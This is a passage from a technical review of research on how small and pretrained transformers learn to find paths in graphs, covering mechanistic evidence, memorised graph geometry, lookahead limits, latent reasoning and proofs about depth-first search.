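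Brinkmann and colleagues first looked for evidence of the chain with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from the model's internal state. After the first layer, a probe could recover each edge perfectly from the token for the edge's end node. Before that layer, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.11. Probes give correlational evidence, because a model may store information it never uses.

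They then used causal scrubbing, which swaps part of the model's internal state between examples. Suppose two different trees both have node 6 two edges above the goal. If the head in layer 3 contributes only the identity of that node, its output for one tree should work equally well for the other. Brinkmann and colleagues made these swaps and measured the share of performance that survived:

(loss after the swap − loss of a random guesser) / (normal loss − loss of a random guesser)

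For paths of up to five edges, this was close to 100 per cent. The test is stronger than the one Saparov and colleagues used because it checks how the rest of the model uses the head's output. It also goes further than the attention maps of Huang and colleagues.

To test the extra chains, they replaced the internal state at the working-memory tokens with the state from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, hardly any at five, and a large effect on longer ones. So the model depends on these tokens, though not on them alone, when a path is too long for its layers to chain backward all the way from the goal.

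Brinkmann and colleagues shuffled the edges in training to prevent the model from using their order, but they analysed only lists in backward order, in which the edges nearest the leaves come first and those at the root come last. They say that preliminary observations suggest similar mechanisms for other orders, with small differences such as the choice of working-memory tokens. The causal evidence therefore applies only to one favourable order, and a model with causal attention might well handle another order differently.

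The model also uses a shortcut alongside the search. Its last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This is the rule from the layered graph, and it often works here because the trees are small. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes, leaving three for all the wrong branches. At most three of the 12 steps then involve a choice, and a wrong child often has no children.

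The evidence for this rule is weaker than for backward chaining. Probes could recover the current node's children and whether they were leaves, and Brinkmann and colleagues traced how the two attention heads raise or lower the scores of different nodes. They did not remove the rule to measure how many answers depend on it.

The small trees also limit what we can conclude from the 99.7 per cent. A path to the goal and a competing branch from the root share only the root, so in a tree with 15 edges the lookahead can't be more than 7. The model can therefore get nearly every answer right by searching on short paths and making informed guesses on long ones.

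It is hard to tell why one model learned mainly to chain and the others to merge sets. Brinkmann and colleagues used causal attention, smaller graphs and far fewer examples. Causal attention may discourage merging sets at every node, because a node can't collect a set from edges later in the list.

### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues' success at 41 nodes was hard to extend to other training runs. They trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs, varying the maximum graph size from 8 to 50 nodes and using 14 random seeds for each size. A run counted as converged if its training accuracy reached at least 99.5 per cent. The share of runs that had converged after 236 million examples fell towards zero as the maximum graph size increased.

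Larger graphs also allow longer lookahead, so this experiment doesn't show whether graph size or lookahead causes the difficulty. The amount of training probably matters too. The successful 41-node models had seen 883 million examples, nearly four times as many.

To find out whether larger models would help, Saparov and colleagues fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and trained models with 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters, using four seeds for each. The larger models got through the first part of training faster but then stalled at about the same loss as the smaller ones. The time a model took to get past this point and solve the task had no clear relation to its size. Decoder-only models with up to 60.4 million parameters, which used a more common way of encoding positions, behaved similarly.

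Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger will not give them robust search abilities. Their experiments support the narrower claim that extra width didn't make the task easier to learn within the range tested. Results varied widely between seeds, and language models in general use are far larger than 60 million parameters. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the ability might emerge at much larger sizes, or with a curriculum that starts with easier graphs.

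### Writing the search down

Saparov and colleagues also tested two ways of letting a model write out its search, again with small models trained from scratch.

In the first, the model continued a depth-first search. For example, given the path-star graph and the visited nodes 29, 41, 17, 8, 33, it must give another neighbour of 29, either 12 or 5. Models with three layers learned this at every graph size tested, which suggests that the number of layers needn't grow with the graph. But larger graphs took more training. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, bigger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computation overall, because they used more on each example.

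A separate problem was that graphs from the naive generator rarely require long returns, in which the search backs up over many nodes, just as they rarely require much lookahead in the original task. Saparov and colleagues found that inserting blank tokens at random between the visited nodes during training helped a model learn longer returns but did not make larger graphs easier to learn.

The second method, selection-inference, splits each search step in two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, and then names such a child. If it has followed 29→41 and 41→17, it may select 29 or 17. If it selects 29, it must then name 12 or 5. Four-layer models also struggled as the graphs grew, and larger models did no better on graphs of up to 45 nodes.

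The models learned to select a node but did poorly at naming its child on large graphs. This is surprising because naming a child requires no lookahead. The model only has to find an edge that leaves the given node and that the search has not used yet. So at least part of the difficulty with large graphs must come from something other than lookahead, such as finding the right edge among many.

In both experiments, the models learned single steps from correct partial searches. The results don't show how well a model would complete a whole search from its own output, and they don't cover pretrained models that have learned to reason at length before answering.

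### A proof that one layer can trace back and reverse the path

Written steps can greatly reduce the depth a model needs, as a theoretical result demonstrates. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that a transformer with a single layer can learn to find paths in trees if it writes out enough steps. They studied two tasks. In the first, the model writes the path from the goal back to the root. In the second, it writes that path and then reverses it. For the arm 29, 12, 6, 59, 2, the second output would be

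59, 6, 12, 29, 12, 6, 59, 2

In the first half, the model writes out its backward chaining. At each step, one attention head finds the edge that ends in the current node and outputs the node where it starts. When the model reaches the root, a second head changes a marker from "backward" to "forward". The first head can then look up the steps already written and follow them in the other direction. This model reuses the same layer for every written step, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' model needs a layer for each edge it climbs.

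Yang and colleagues also proved that gradient descent finds the weights for this procedure. When the weights start at zero, training on perfect binary trees (in which every parent has two children and all leaves are equally deep) brings the loss as close to zero as desired. The bound on the number of training steps needed to bring the loss below ε grows roughly as 1/ε for the backward task and 1/ε³ᐟ² for the reversed one.

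The learned rule is also guaranteed to work on trees of other shapes and sizes, as long as their nodes use names from the training vocabulary and the training loss is small enough for the tree in question. In experiments, models trained on perfect binary trees solved 1,024 random trees whose nodes had between zero and three children.

The edges were in random order, but the architecture ignores the order of the edge list anyway. Each edge enters the model as one unit containing both of its nodes, and the attention formula contains no information about position. The models of Saparov and colleagues and of Brinkmann and colleagues, by contrast, read the two nodes of an edge as separate tokens and had to learn to connect them.

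The experiments tracked the loss and the weights but did not intervene on the model's internal state. This is less of a weakness here than in a larger model because, under the theorem, the output follows directly from the weights. As training continues, the weights make each node attend almost entirely to its own name, and the next lookup follows from that. In the experiments, the weights developed as predicted.

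The proof assumes a great deal, however. Yang and colleagues fixed many of the attention weights at zero, trained only the rest, and gave the node names orthogonal embeddings. Most importantly, the training answers already contained the backward path, with teacher forcing at every step, so the model didn't have to learn on its own to start from the goal. Frydenlund's models often failed to learn this.

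The method also depends on each node having only one parent. In a graph with edges s→a, u→a and a→t, tracing back from t leads to a, but the next lookup finds both s and u. If the trace follows u, which has no incoming edge, it ends without reaching s. To handle such graphs, a model must keep track of several possibilities, as set merging does, or write down its wrong turns and go back.

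## Path-finding from stored reachability or distance

In the path-finding experiments described so far, each question came with its own graph. A model can instead memorise one graph during training, so that the prompt names only s and t. The prompt then contains no edges to search and no edge order to exploit. The model could answer by looking up which neighbour leads to t, as an internet router looks up where to send a packet next.

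### Two tables in the weights

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on paths from a single directed graph. Each training line gives the source s, the target t and then the path, so "A D A C D" stands for the path A→C→D. At test time, the model gets a new pair of nodes and has to complete the line.

An ideal solver for this task needs two tables. The adjacency table has A(i, k) = 1 if there is an edge from i to k, and the reachability table has R(t, k) = 1 if k can reach t. From the current node i, the solver moves to any k for which both entries are 1, and repeats this until it arrives at t. It doesn't need to look ahead, because the reachability table records which targets each node can reach.

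Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out this rule if its embeddings are large enough for the graph. In the simplified model they analyse, the score of each candidate k is a sum:

score(k) = Wᴹ(i, k) + Wⱽ(t, k)

The first term comes from the feed-forward weights and depends on the current node. The second comes from attention to the goal node. Training pushes the first term towards the adjacency table and the second towards the reachability table, but only as far as the training paths show them. The model records that k can reach t only if some training path to t passes through k after the path's starting node.

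A graph with edges A→C, B→C and C→D shows the consequence when the task is to find a path from A to D. The table gives idealised scores for the step after A, with 1 for each stored entry. D counts as reachable from itself.

| Training paths | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|
| B→C→D and A→C | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B→C, A→C and C→D | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Both training sets contain every edge. With the first, the model has seen C on the way to D, so it picks C and then D, although it never saw a path from A to D. With the second, it has seen A→C and C→D only on separate lines, so C and D tie as the next node and the model may write A→D, an edge that doesn't exist. To avoid this error, it would have to infer from the edge C→D that C leads to D and enter that in the reachability table.

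Next-token prediction does not train a model to raise the score of a node that never appeared on a path to the goal t. The loss is lowest when the model's predictions match how often each next node follows a given current node and goal in the training data, and raising that score moves the predictions away from those frequencies.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary transformers trained on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. The one-layer models put almost all their attention on the goal. The weights for nodes that could reach the goal, but never did so in the training data, were hardly higher than those for nodes that couldn't reach it. Using up to six layers and six heads did not remove the difficulty.

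To measure it, they sorted test pairs by degree. A pair has degree 0 if the training set records that s reaches t, and degree 1 if it records this for a neighbour of s but not for s. At degree 2, the nearest node recorded as reaching t is two edges from s. Degree 3 covers all harder pairs. In the example, the pair A, D has degree 1 with the first training set and degree 2 with the second.

### Extra targets

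Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested whether predicting two nodes ahead helps models find paths. They trained one-layer models on random graphs with 100 nodes and no cycles. The training data covered 10 per cent of the connected pairs, plus every edge. A transfer layer turns the model's scores for the next node into scores for the node after that. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

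| Training | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two tokens | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| Three tokens | 90.8 | 83.4 | 62.2 | 34.6 |
| Two tokens, true next node supplied | 94.1 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 39.3 |
| The same, with a six-layer transfer layer | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |

With next-token training, 89 per cent of all test paths were correct, because most pairs required no joining. This total alone does not show the failure at degree 3. Scores at degree 2 are well above zero partly because a model can guess a neighbour of s that happens to lead to t.

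The second target helps because the transfer layer learns the edges. Suppose a training path to t runs i→x→k, and the edge y→k appears elsewhere in the data. If the model gives k too low a probability as the second node ahead, training raises the score of every node with a known edge to k, including both x and y. The model thus records that y can reach t, even though no training path to t went through y. The same update can also strengthen an edge i→y that doesn't exist, which adds some noise to the adjacency table.

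Supplying the true next node to the transfer layer improved the results further. It also makes the one-edge lookup possible, but here the transfer layer should learn that lookup, since the model needs correct edges before it can join them.

The gains depend on model size. On graphs with 300 nodes and 120-dimensional embeddings, two-token training scored 50.1 per cent at degree 2, compared with 56.2 for next-token training. With 320 dimensions, it scored slightly higher, 57.5 against 55.9. Huang and colleagues also reproduced the failure to join paths, and found that multi-token training overtook next-token training with more data.

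### Rewards and exploration

Reinforcement learning changes which paths a model is trained on. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) first trained one-layer models on example paths and then had them generate their own.

Policy gradient methods make the model's rewarded answers more likely. If a correct path earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the loss is the same as in supervised training on the model's own correct paths. Any advantage over further training on the original examples must therefore come from exploration. When the model happens to find a new path to t, training adds the nodes along it to the reachability table. Test accuracy rose with policy gradient training and fell with further training on the original examples.

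After the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs, its answers continued to lose variety until it gave only one path per pair, and its test accuracy fell. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserved more variety but limited training accuracy.

Q-learning comes closer to filling the gap. It estimates the value of each step, which is the step's immediate reward plus the value of the best step after it. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for arriving at t and subtracted 1 for using an edge that doesn't exist. In the four-node graph with D as the goal, the step C→D is worth 1. The step A→C has no immediate reward, but its value includes the 1 from C→D, so Q-learning joins the two edges without any example that contains both. The step A→D is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so it no longer ties with A→C.

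They prove that, for any next node k other than t, the scores approach A(i, k) + R(t, k) − 1, where A and R are the true tables, not the observed ones. But the proof assumes that training keeps trying every combination of goal, current node and next node, and a graph with 100 nodes has a million of these. Q-learning also needed rewards for individual steps. When it rewarded only complete correct paths, accuracy fell to almost zero.

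A model with incomplete tables could instead learn to detect its mistakes. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) builds on the same two-table account. Its model learns to write an abort token after an invalid step, and a surrounding program then restarts it from the original prompt. This gives the model another attempt without changing its tables.

### Path-star graphs learned by heart

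Small models usually fail to learn the path-star task when the graph is in the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that small models can learn the task when they memorise the graph, even if it has thousands of arms.

They trained transformers from scratch on one fixed path-star graph. Some examples gave a node and asked for one of its neighbours, and together these covered every edge in both directions. Others gave the last node of an arm and asked for the whole path from the root. These path examples covered 75 per cent of the arms. The test used the remaining arms, for which the model had seen every edge but never the whole path.

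The largest graphs had 50,000 nodes. With 10,000 arms, a random guess at the first step is right 0.01 per cent of the time, but the models' accuracy on unseen arms reached 100 per cent in the best cases. The models also succeeded on paths of 6 to 10 edges in graphs of up to 10,000 nodes, though not always perfectly. Mamba models gave similar results.

The one-edge lookup can't explain the difference, because the models also learned the first step when it was their only path-finding target. For the same reason, the later nodes can't have helped. All the arms had the same length, so the training data contained no shorter versions of the problem. If the models had to retrieve the edges one at a time, they would have to learn the same long chain of lookups that is so hard to learn when the graph is in the prompt.

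Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the success to how the model stores the edges. They contrast two kinds of memory. In associative memory, each node has an arbitrary vector, and a separate weight matrix records which nodes are neighbours. In geometric memory, the information is in the vectors themselves, so nodes close together in the graph have similar vectors even if they never appeared in the same training example.

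Take the earlier graph with arms through 12, 41 and 5, and suppose the model has memorised it. The goal, 2, might have the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), and the three possible first steps might have these:

| Node | Vector | Dot product with node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.74 |
| 41 | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.18 |
| 5 | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.10 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the task becomes easy. The model only has to choose the root's neighbour whose vector best matches the goal's. This takes one comparison, however long the arm is.

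In the trained models, the last node of an arm did have a vector closer to that of the first node of its own arm than to those of the first nodes of other arms. This was true even of models trained only on edges, which could then learn the first step with further training and apply it to unseen arms. When the node vectors were frozen, so that no geometry could form, the models failed to learn the task. This result is stronger evidence than the similarity of the vectors, because it shows that learning the task depends on being able to change them.

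The path-star graph suits this method particularly well. Removing the root leaves separate arms, so the model only has to identify which nodes are on the same arm. In a graph where many routes cross, a nearby node may still be a dead end. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report some success on tree-shaped variants, but say it is unclear how far the result extends to other graphs, large pretrained models or ordinary language.

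Their result also seems to conflict with the finding that models fail to join paths. They suspect that Wang and colleagues' models failed because they trained only on paths and did not memorise the edges separately. That can't be the whole answer, since Zhong and colleagues included every edge as a one-step path and their models still failed. But those examples ran in only one direction, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that reverse edges were critical on their large graphs. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time on the same graph.

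### Why a geometry forms at all

The larger puzzle is why the model doesn't simply store a list of edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues test several obvious answers and reject them:

- The model doesn't need a path-finding objective, because the geometry also forms when it trains only on edges.
- It has room for a list. With vectors of about 400 dimensions, a single layer could in principle store some 160,000 associations. On tiny graphs, models with frozen vectors did fit the edges as a list.
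- The list is easier to learn. On a tiny path-star graph, it took two training steps, while the geometry took about 100.
- The geometry isn't much more compact. For sparse graphs such as the path-star, the list is at most about twice as complex by their measures.

They offer a partial explanation from a simpler model, which has only a vector for each node and no layers in between. Training on edges makes those vectors line up with a few leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, which describe the graph's large-scale structure. Multiplying the adjacency matrix by itself many times counts routes of many steps, and the same eigenvectors dominate the result. Vectors built from them therefore reflect long-range connections.

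But the simpler model can't store an ordinary list of edges. Its behaviour shows where a geometry could come from, but doesn't explain why a deeper model that could store the list ends up with the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also have no general way to separate the two kinds of memory inside a deep network. They conjecture that transformers use a mixture of the two, because the simpler model's geometry is much tidier than a transformer's.

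### A map made from the prompt

A model can also build a map of a graph it has never seen. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer decoder-only transformers to find shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. They listed the edges in the prompt, shuffled them and relabelled the nodes for every example, and tested only on graphs absent from training. The models gave a shortest path 99.42 per cent of the time. One-layer models could not learn the task.

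Cohen and colleagues propose that the model places every edge at a point in space and then moves towards the goal, a method they call Spectral Line Navigation. They found no sign of a search that spreads out step by step.

The first stage uses the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph. Two of these nodes are joined if their edges share an endpoint. The method computes the line graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each joined pair, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two nodes' numbers of neighbours. Each edge's coordinates are its entries in the eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues. Edges close together in the graph tend to get similar coordinates.

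Consider the graph x–s–a–t, where x is a dead end. Its line graph is a chain of three nodes, and the first useful eigenvector gives these coordinates:

| Edge | Coordinate |
|---|---|
| x–s | 0.71 |
| s–a | 0 |
| a–t | −0.71 |

At s, the method compares the edges that touch s with the edges that touch t. The only edge at t is a–t, which is 0.71 away from s–a and 1.41 away from x–s, so the method moves to a. At a, the edge a–t is itself available, at distance zero, so the method moves to t. At each step, the method greedily takes the closest edge without checking whether the route beyond it works.

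Parts of the trained models match this method. After the first layer, the distances between the models' edge representations correlate strongly with the distances the eigenvectors give, with a correlation of 0.92 for the model with four heads. In the second layer, some attention heads attend to edges at the current node and others to edges at the goal. Cohen and colleagues also ran the method as an ordinary program, which found the shortest path in 99.32 per cent of test cases.

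The close match in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. About 80 per cent of graphs needed only one eigenvector, but others needed more, and Cohen and colleagues describe the number used as the number each graph required for success. If they chose that number by checking the answer, 99.32 per cent is the share of cases in which some number of eigenvectors works, and a model can't check the answer in this way. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the model and the program fail on the same graphs.

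The evidence from inside the models is correlational, since Cohen and colleagues did not alter an edge's representation to see whether the path changed. They did test one prediction, that models with fewer than 45 hidden dimensions would fail, because a graph with 10 nodes has up to 45 edges. Models with 64 dimensions learned the task and one with 32 did not, although it could learn graphs limited to 25 edges. This fits their account, but many other methods would also need more capacity to handle more edges. It's also odd that the model would need so many dimensions if one eigenvector is usually enough.

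Cohen and colleagues did not test graphs with more than 10 nodes, so nobody knows whether the method works on larger ones. Even on small graphs, the models had the most trouble when many routes were only slightly longer than the shortest.

### Does any of this count as search?

A model that has memorised a graph can't meet the working criterion for search, because new node names would leave it with no information about the edges. It could still search its memory by retrieving stored edges one at a time and joining them. The models with incomplete reachability tables evidently don't do this, since they fail when the answer requires a join that training didn't provide.

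With Q-learning or a geometric memory, the model joins edges into paths during training, then uses the stored result when it answers. Q-learning passes values backward from the goal along the edges, which resembles backward search spread over many training examples. A correct answer from such a model is good evidence that it has learned that graph, but no evidence that it could find a path in another.

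Spectral Line Navigation has a better claim to being search. The model works from the edges in the prompt, and its answers remain correct when the edges and labels change, so it meets the criterion within the tested sizes. It doesn't explore branches as breadth-first search does, or collect sets of reachable nodes as the set-merging models do. It also isn't guaranteed to find the path, because two edges can be close on the map without the shortest route running through them. It is an approximate form of search if search means computing a path from the edges, but however accurate its answers are, it doesn't qualify if search requires trying alternatives and rejecting those that fail.

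## How far ahead models can look, with and without intermediate steps

Saparov and colleagues' small transformers handled a lookahead of 20 in a single forward pass, but their training graphs also included every shorter lookahead. Xu and colleagues trained each model on star graphs of one fixed depth, without the help of shorter lookaheads, and looked for the depth at which training stopped working.

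### Answers in one forward pass

Each graph has k arms, each with m nodes after s, where k is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. The edges and node names are in random order, and the model must output only the first step. The loss covers no other node of the path, so there are no later nodes to predict with the one-edge lookup.

The depth m is one more than the number of backward lookups, so the running example, with three lookups, has m = 4. Xu and colleagues started at m = 3 and kept lengthening the arms while the model beat guessing by a statistically significant margin for at least one value of k.

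The table shows the greatest depth at which each model learned the task. The small transformer had eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, and started from random weights. The others are pretrained models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned.

| Model | Training examples | Greatest depth learned | Numbers of arms solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
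| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | all five |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | all five |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

A model's skill score (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect accuracy) was at least 0.96 when it succeeded and close to zero when it failed, whether the failure came at the same depth or the next.

These results agree with those of Bachmann and Nagarajan, whose small transformer also failed at a depth of four, the smallest they tested. Their argument suggests that one extra node could matter so much because each further lookup multiplies the number of procedures that training must choose among. The failure they reported did not show that next-token training can never discover a backward trace.

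The small transformer did not reach depth 4 even with 16 or 32 layers, more attention heads or wider vectors. In training, it first learned to name some neighbour of s, which raised its accuracy to 1/k. Then either its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent or it began to memorise the training graphs. With ten arms, it didn't even learn to name a neighbour reliably. The pretrained models did this easily, so scale helped more with the number of arms than with their length.

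Xu and colleagues describe these depths as a ceiling on what training can discover, but the last column of the table suggests the limit is less firm. Qwen 3-32B learned depth 5 with four and five arms but not with two or three. GPT-4o learned it with three, five and ten arms but not with four. There is no obvious reason why four arms should be harder than ten, so some of these failures may be unlucky training runs. The larger models also trained on far fewer examples.

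The pretrained models had some skill at the task before fine-tuning. GPT-4o, for example, reached skill scores of up to 0.60 at depth 4 when the prompt contained solved examples. Fine-tuning on 100 examples may have strengthened a procedure it already had, so only the small transformer's results cleanly measure the discovery of a new procedure.

Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they prompted the version dated 5 March 2026 with its reasoning switched off. With solved examples in the prompt, it stayed above chance up to depth 7, but its skill had already fallen by then, from at least 0.98 at depth 4 to between 0.70 and 0.92 at depth 5 and between 0.36 and 0.76 at depth 6.

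Without solved examples, they put its limit at 5, but it scored between 0.10 and 0.23 at depth 6 for every value of k. With only 100 test questions, none of these scores passed the strict significance threshold. The same scores on 2,048 questions, as many as the Qwen models answered, would all have passed.

### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

A model can apply a strategy to longer arms than it can learn the strategy from. Xu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on deeper graphs without further training. Qwen 3-32B, trained at depth 5, stayed above chance up to depth 8. GPT-4o reached depth 9 according to the paper's results section, although the abstract gives 8 as the maximum. Training either model directly on depth 6 had failed.

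On these deeper graphs, the models often named a node too far along the correct arm, such as 6 instead of 12. Such answers made up 95 per cent of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. We would expect these errors if the model traced back from the goal but stopped too early. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's formal definition of these errors compares the distance to the goal with the number of arms, when it would make sense to compare it with their length.

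The same kinds of model can solve much deeper graphs when trained differently. When the training answers wrote out the backward trace, models solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 updates. Xu and colleagues also trained the small transformer on written traces, then gradually removed the written steps. It could then solve two-armed graphs of depth 6 in a single pass, twice the depth it had learned to solve from final answers. This method worked less well on graphs with more arms.

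Xu and colleagues conclude that if models can't plan far ahead internally, they have to write their plans down, which would help AI safety because people can monitor the written plans. The evidence supports this only for strategies that a model must discover from final answers to problems of a single difficulty. The training data of a large model may well contain easy and hard versions of the same problem, which would make longer lookahead easier to learn.

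### Hidden steps before the answer

A model can also do more computation before it answers, without writing anything readable. One method inserts pause tokens, blank tokens that give the model extra positions to work with. They don't let it do more steps in sequence, because every position still passes through the same number of layers. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input, so each hidden step can build on the one before.

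Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, compared these methods in small transformers trained from scratch. Each problem lists the edges of a directed graph as shuffled statements of the form "A is B". It then names a start node and two candidates, only one of which the start node can reach. The model must say which, so guessing is right half the time. The five versions had the same four-layer design:

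- The direct model answers immediately.
- The pause model first processes six pause tokens.
- The chain-of-thought model writes the shortest proof and then the answer.
- The full latent model takes six hidden steps and can still look back at the prompt when it answers.
- The bottleneck latent model also takes six hidden steps, but must answer from those six internal states alone.

All five models were trained on 400,000 problems in which the correct candidate was 3 to 6 edges away, but only the chain-of-thought model's training data included proofs.

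On new problems in that range, both latent models were nearly perfect and the pause model was close behind. The chain-of-thought model was accurate overall but did worse on the longer problems, and the direct model came last. Cheng and Zhang then tested distances of 7 to 12 edges. The bottleneck model did best, slightly ahead of the full latent model, and both clearly beat the pause and direct models. The chain-of-thought model was the worst of the five at these distances.

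This doesn't show how well the models handle distance, because the longer problems came from a different generator. In the training graphs, the correct candidate tended to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one. In the longer test graphs, the generator added edges only to nodes off the two main paths, so both candidates had exactly one incoming edge. A model that relied on counting incoming edges couldn't tell the candidates apart, even if the distance had stayed the same.

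Cheng and Zhang tested for such clues with matched pairs of graphs. In one set, they redirected one or two edges outside the proof to end at either the correct or the wrong candidate. The right answer stayed the same, and only the numbers of incoming edges changed. The redirection strongly affected the direct and pause models, but had much less effect on the latent models and hardly any on the chain-of-thought model.

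The other set varied the nodes just after the start. Suppose the start node s has edges to a and b, and only a leads to the correct candidate. Cheng and Zhang moved other edges between a and b so that a had either fewer or more incoming edges, relative to outgoing ones, than b. The chain-of-thought model tended to choose the node with fewer incoming and more outgoing edges, so moving the edges changed both its first step and its final answer. The changes barely affected the other models.

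So a model can learn to write proofs and still choose its first step by a crude rule about edge counts.

The chain-of-thought model may have done so badly on longer paths mainly because it had to write proofs of 7 to 12 steps after training on proofs of 3 to 6. The rule probably isn't the reason, because nodes on the main paths of those graphs have only one incoming edge, so the rule should still tend to favour the correct first step.

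### Evidence for a search in the hidden steps

To find out what the latent models were doing, Cheng and Zhang made a twin of each graph by swapping the ends of two edges, one on each main path and both at the same distance from the start, so that the other candidate became the reachable one. They ran the model on the original graph, replaced its state at one hidden step with the state from the twin, and let it finish.

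If the model searches forward from the start, a swap near the start should affect its early states, and a distant swap should affect only later ones. The bottleneck model followed this pattern on problems with eight edges. The full latent model followed it less clearly, and the pause model didn't follow it at all. When the swap was four edges from the start, replacing the state at the most effective step raised the share of answers that switched to the other candidate by 69.9 percentage points.

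The bottleneck model can answer only from its hidden states, so replacing them predictably changes the answer. The evidence for a step-by-step search comes from the timing.

Cheng and Zhang then looked for the parts of the model that carry out the hidden steps. They kept eight of its 20 components (16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks). On problems with 7 to 12 edges, this smaller circuit chose the same candidate as the full model 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent for random sets of eight.

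One attention head in the last layer finds edges by their first node and passes on their end node. The feed-forward block in that layer helps add this information to the state for the next step. Since six hidden steps were enough for paths of up to 12 edges, a single step must often cover more than one edge. The model remained accurate when Cheng and Zhang gave it five or seven hidden steps instead of six.

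This is good causal evidence of a forward search, but the task is easier than path-finding because the start node s can never reach the wrong candidate. The model only has to work out what s can reach, without deciding which neighbour of s to take.

### Writing out a depth-first search

A written search removes the need to get the first step right. In the running example, a model that tries 41 first could write this depth-first search:

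41, 17, 8, 33, 8, 17, 41, 29, 12, 6, 59, 2

The original question has a lookahead of 4, but no token in this trace requires the model to look beyond the edges of the current node. If the model chooses the wrong arm, it can recover because the trace shows where it has been and how to get back. This makes the answer longer, since the search may cross each edge twice, taking up to 24 moves in this graph with 12 edges.

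Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can carry out this procedure on any directed graph if its internal vectors are wide enough for the number of nodes. In the first layer, each token copies information from the token before it. The second node of each edge then holds the whole edge, and each node in the trace also holds the node the search came from.

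The second layer has two attention heads. The forward head gives a score of about c₁ to every child of the current node, but subtracts that score for nodes already in the trace. The backtracking head gives a lower score, about c₂, to the parent. It attends to all moves into and out of the current node, and each move to a child cancels with the return from that child, leaving only the original move from the parent.

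| Current node | Children scoring c₁ | Parent scoring c₂ | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, coming from 17 | 33 | 17 | 33 |
| 33 | none | 8 | 8 |
| 8, coming back from 33 | none | 17 | 17 |
| 29, coming back from 41 | 12 and 5 | none | 12 or 5 |

Because c₁ is larger than c₂, the model backtracks only when the current node has no unvisited children. Unlike the one-layer method for trees described earlier, this method also works on graphs with cycles and nodes that have several parents.

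Ma and Sojoudi also show that one layer would be inefficient. They measure size as heads times vector width times bits per value, which tracks how much information one layer can bring to a single token, not the number of parameters or the running time. For dense graphs with N nodes, the size of a single layer must grow at least as fast as N², while two layers need only about N log N.

### What more layers could do, and what training finds

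Extra layers can save a written search from some of its wrong turns. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every k ≥ 3, where k is now the number of layers, there is a transformer with a lookahead horizon of

L = 1 + 2^(k−3).

Before each move, this model checks whether the goal is within L − 1 edges of any unvisited child. If so, it moves to such a child. Otherwise, it continues the ordinary depth-first search.

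| Layers | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon L | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |

The second layer collects each node's neighbours, and every later layer except the last doubles the distance covered, similar to the set merging in Saparov and colleagues' models. In the running example, the goal is three edges beyond 12. A four-layer model can check only two edges beyond each child, so it might still start with 41. A five-layer model can check four edges, so it starts with 12.

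The check only determines whether a child is close enough to the goal. The model may therefore take a longer route when several children qualify, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a shorter search overall.

By this formula, eight layers could give a horizon of 33. Xu and colleagues' small transformer also had eight layers, but it learned to handle a depth of 3. Ma and Sojoudi's construction differs from that model because it lets every token attend to the whole prompt and uses special position markers. Still, the contrast shows that we can infer little about what training will find from a proof that suitable weights exist.

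Ma and Sojoudi's learning result covers only the two-layer model, without the extra lookahead. They fixed the first layer and part of the second, initialized the remaining weights in a special form, and trained on correct search traces from a single small graph shape with the node names permuted. Under these conditions, training drives the error towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the trained model eventually gave a valid move in all 64,325 test positions.

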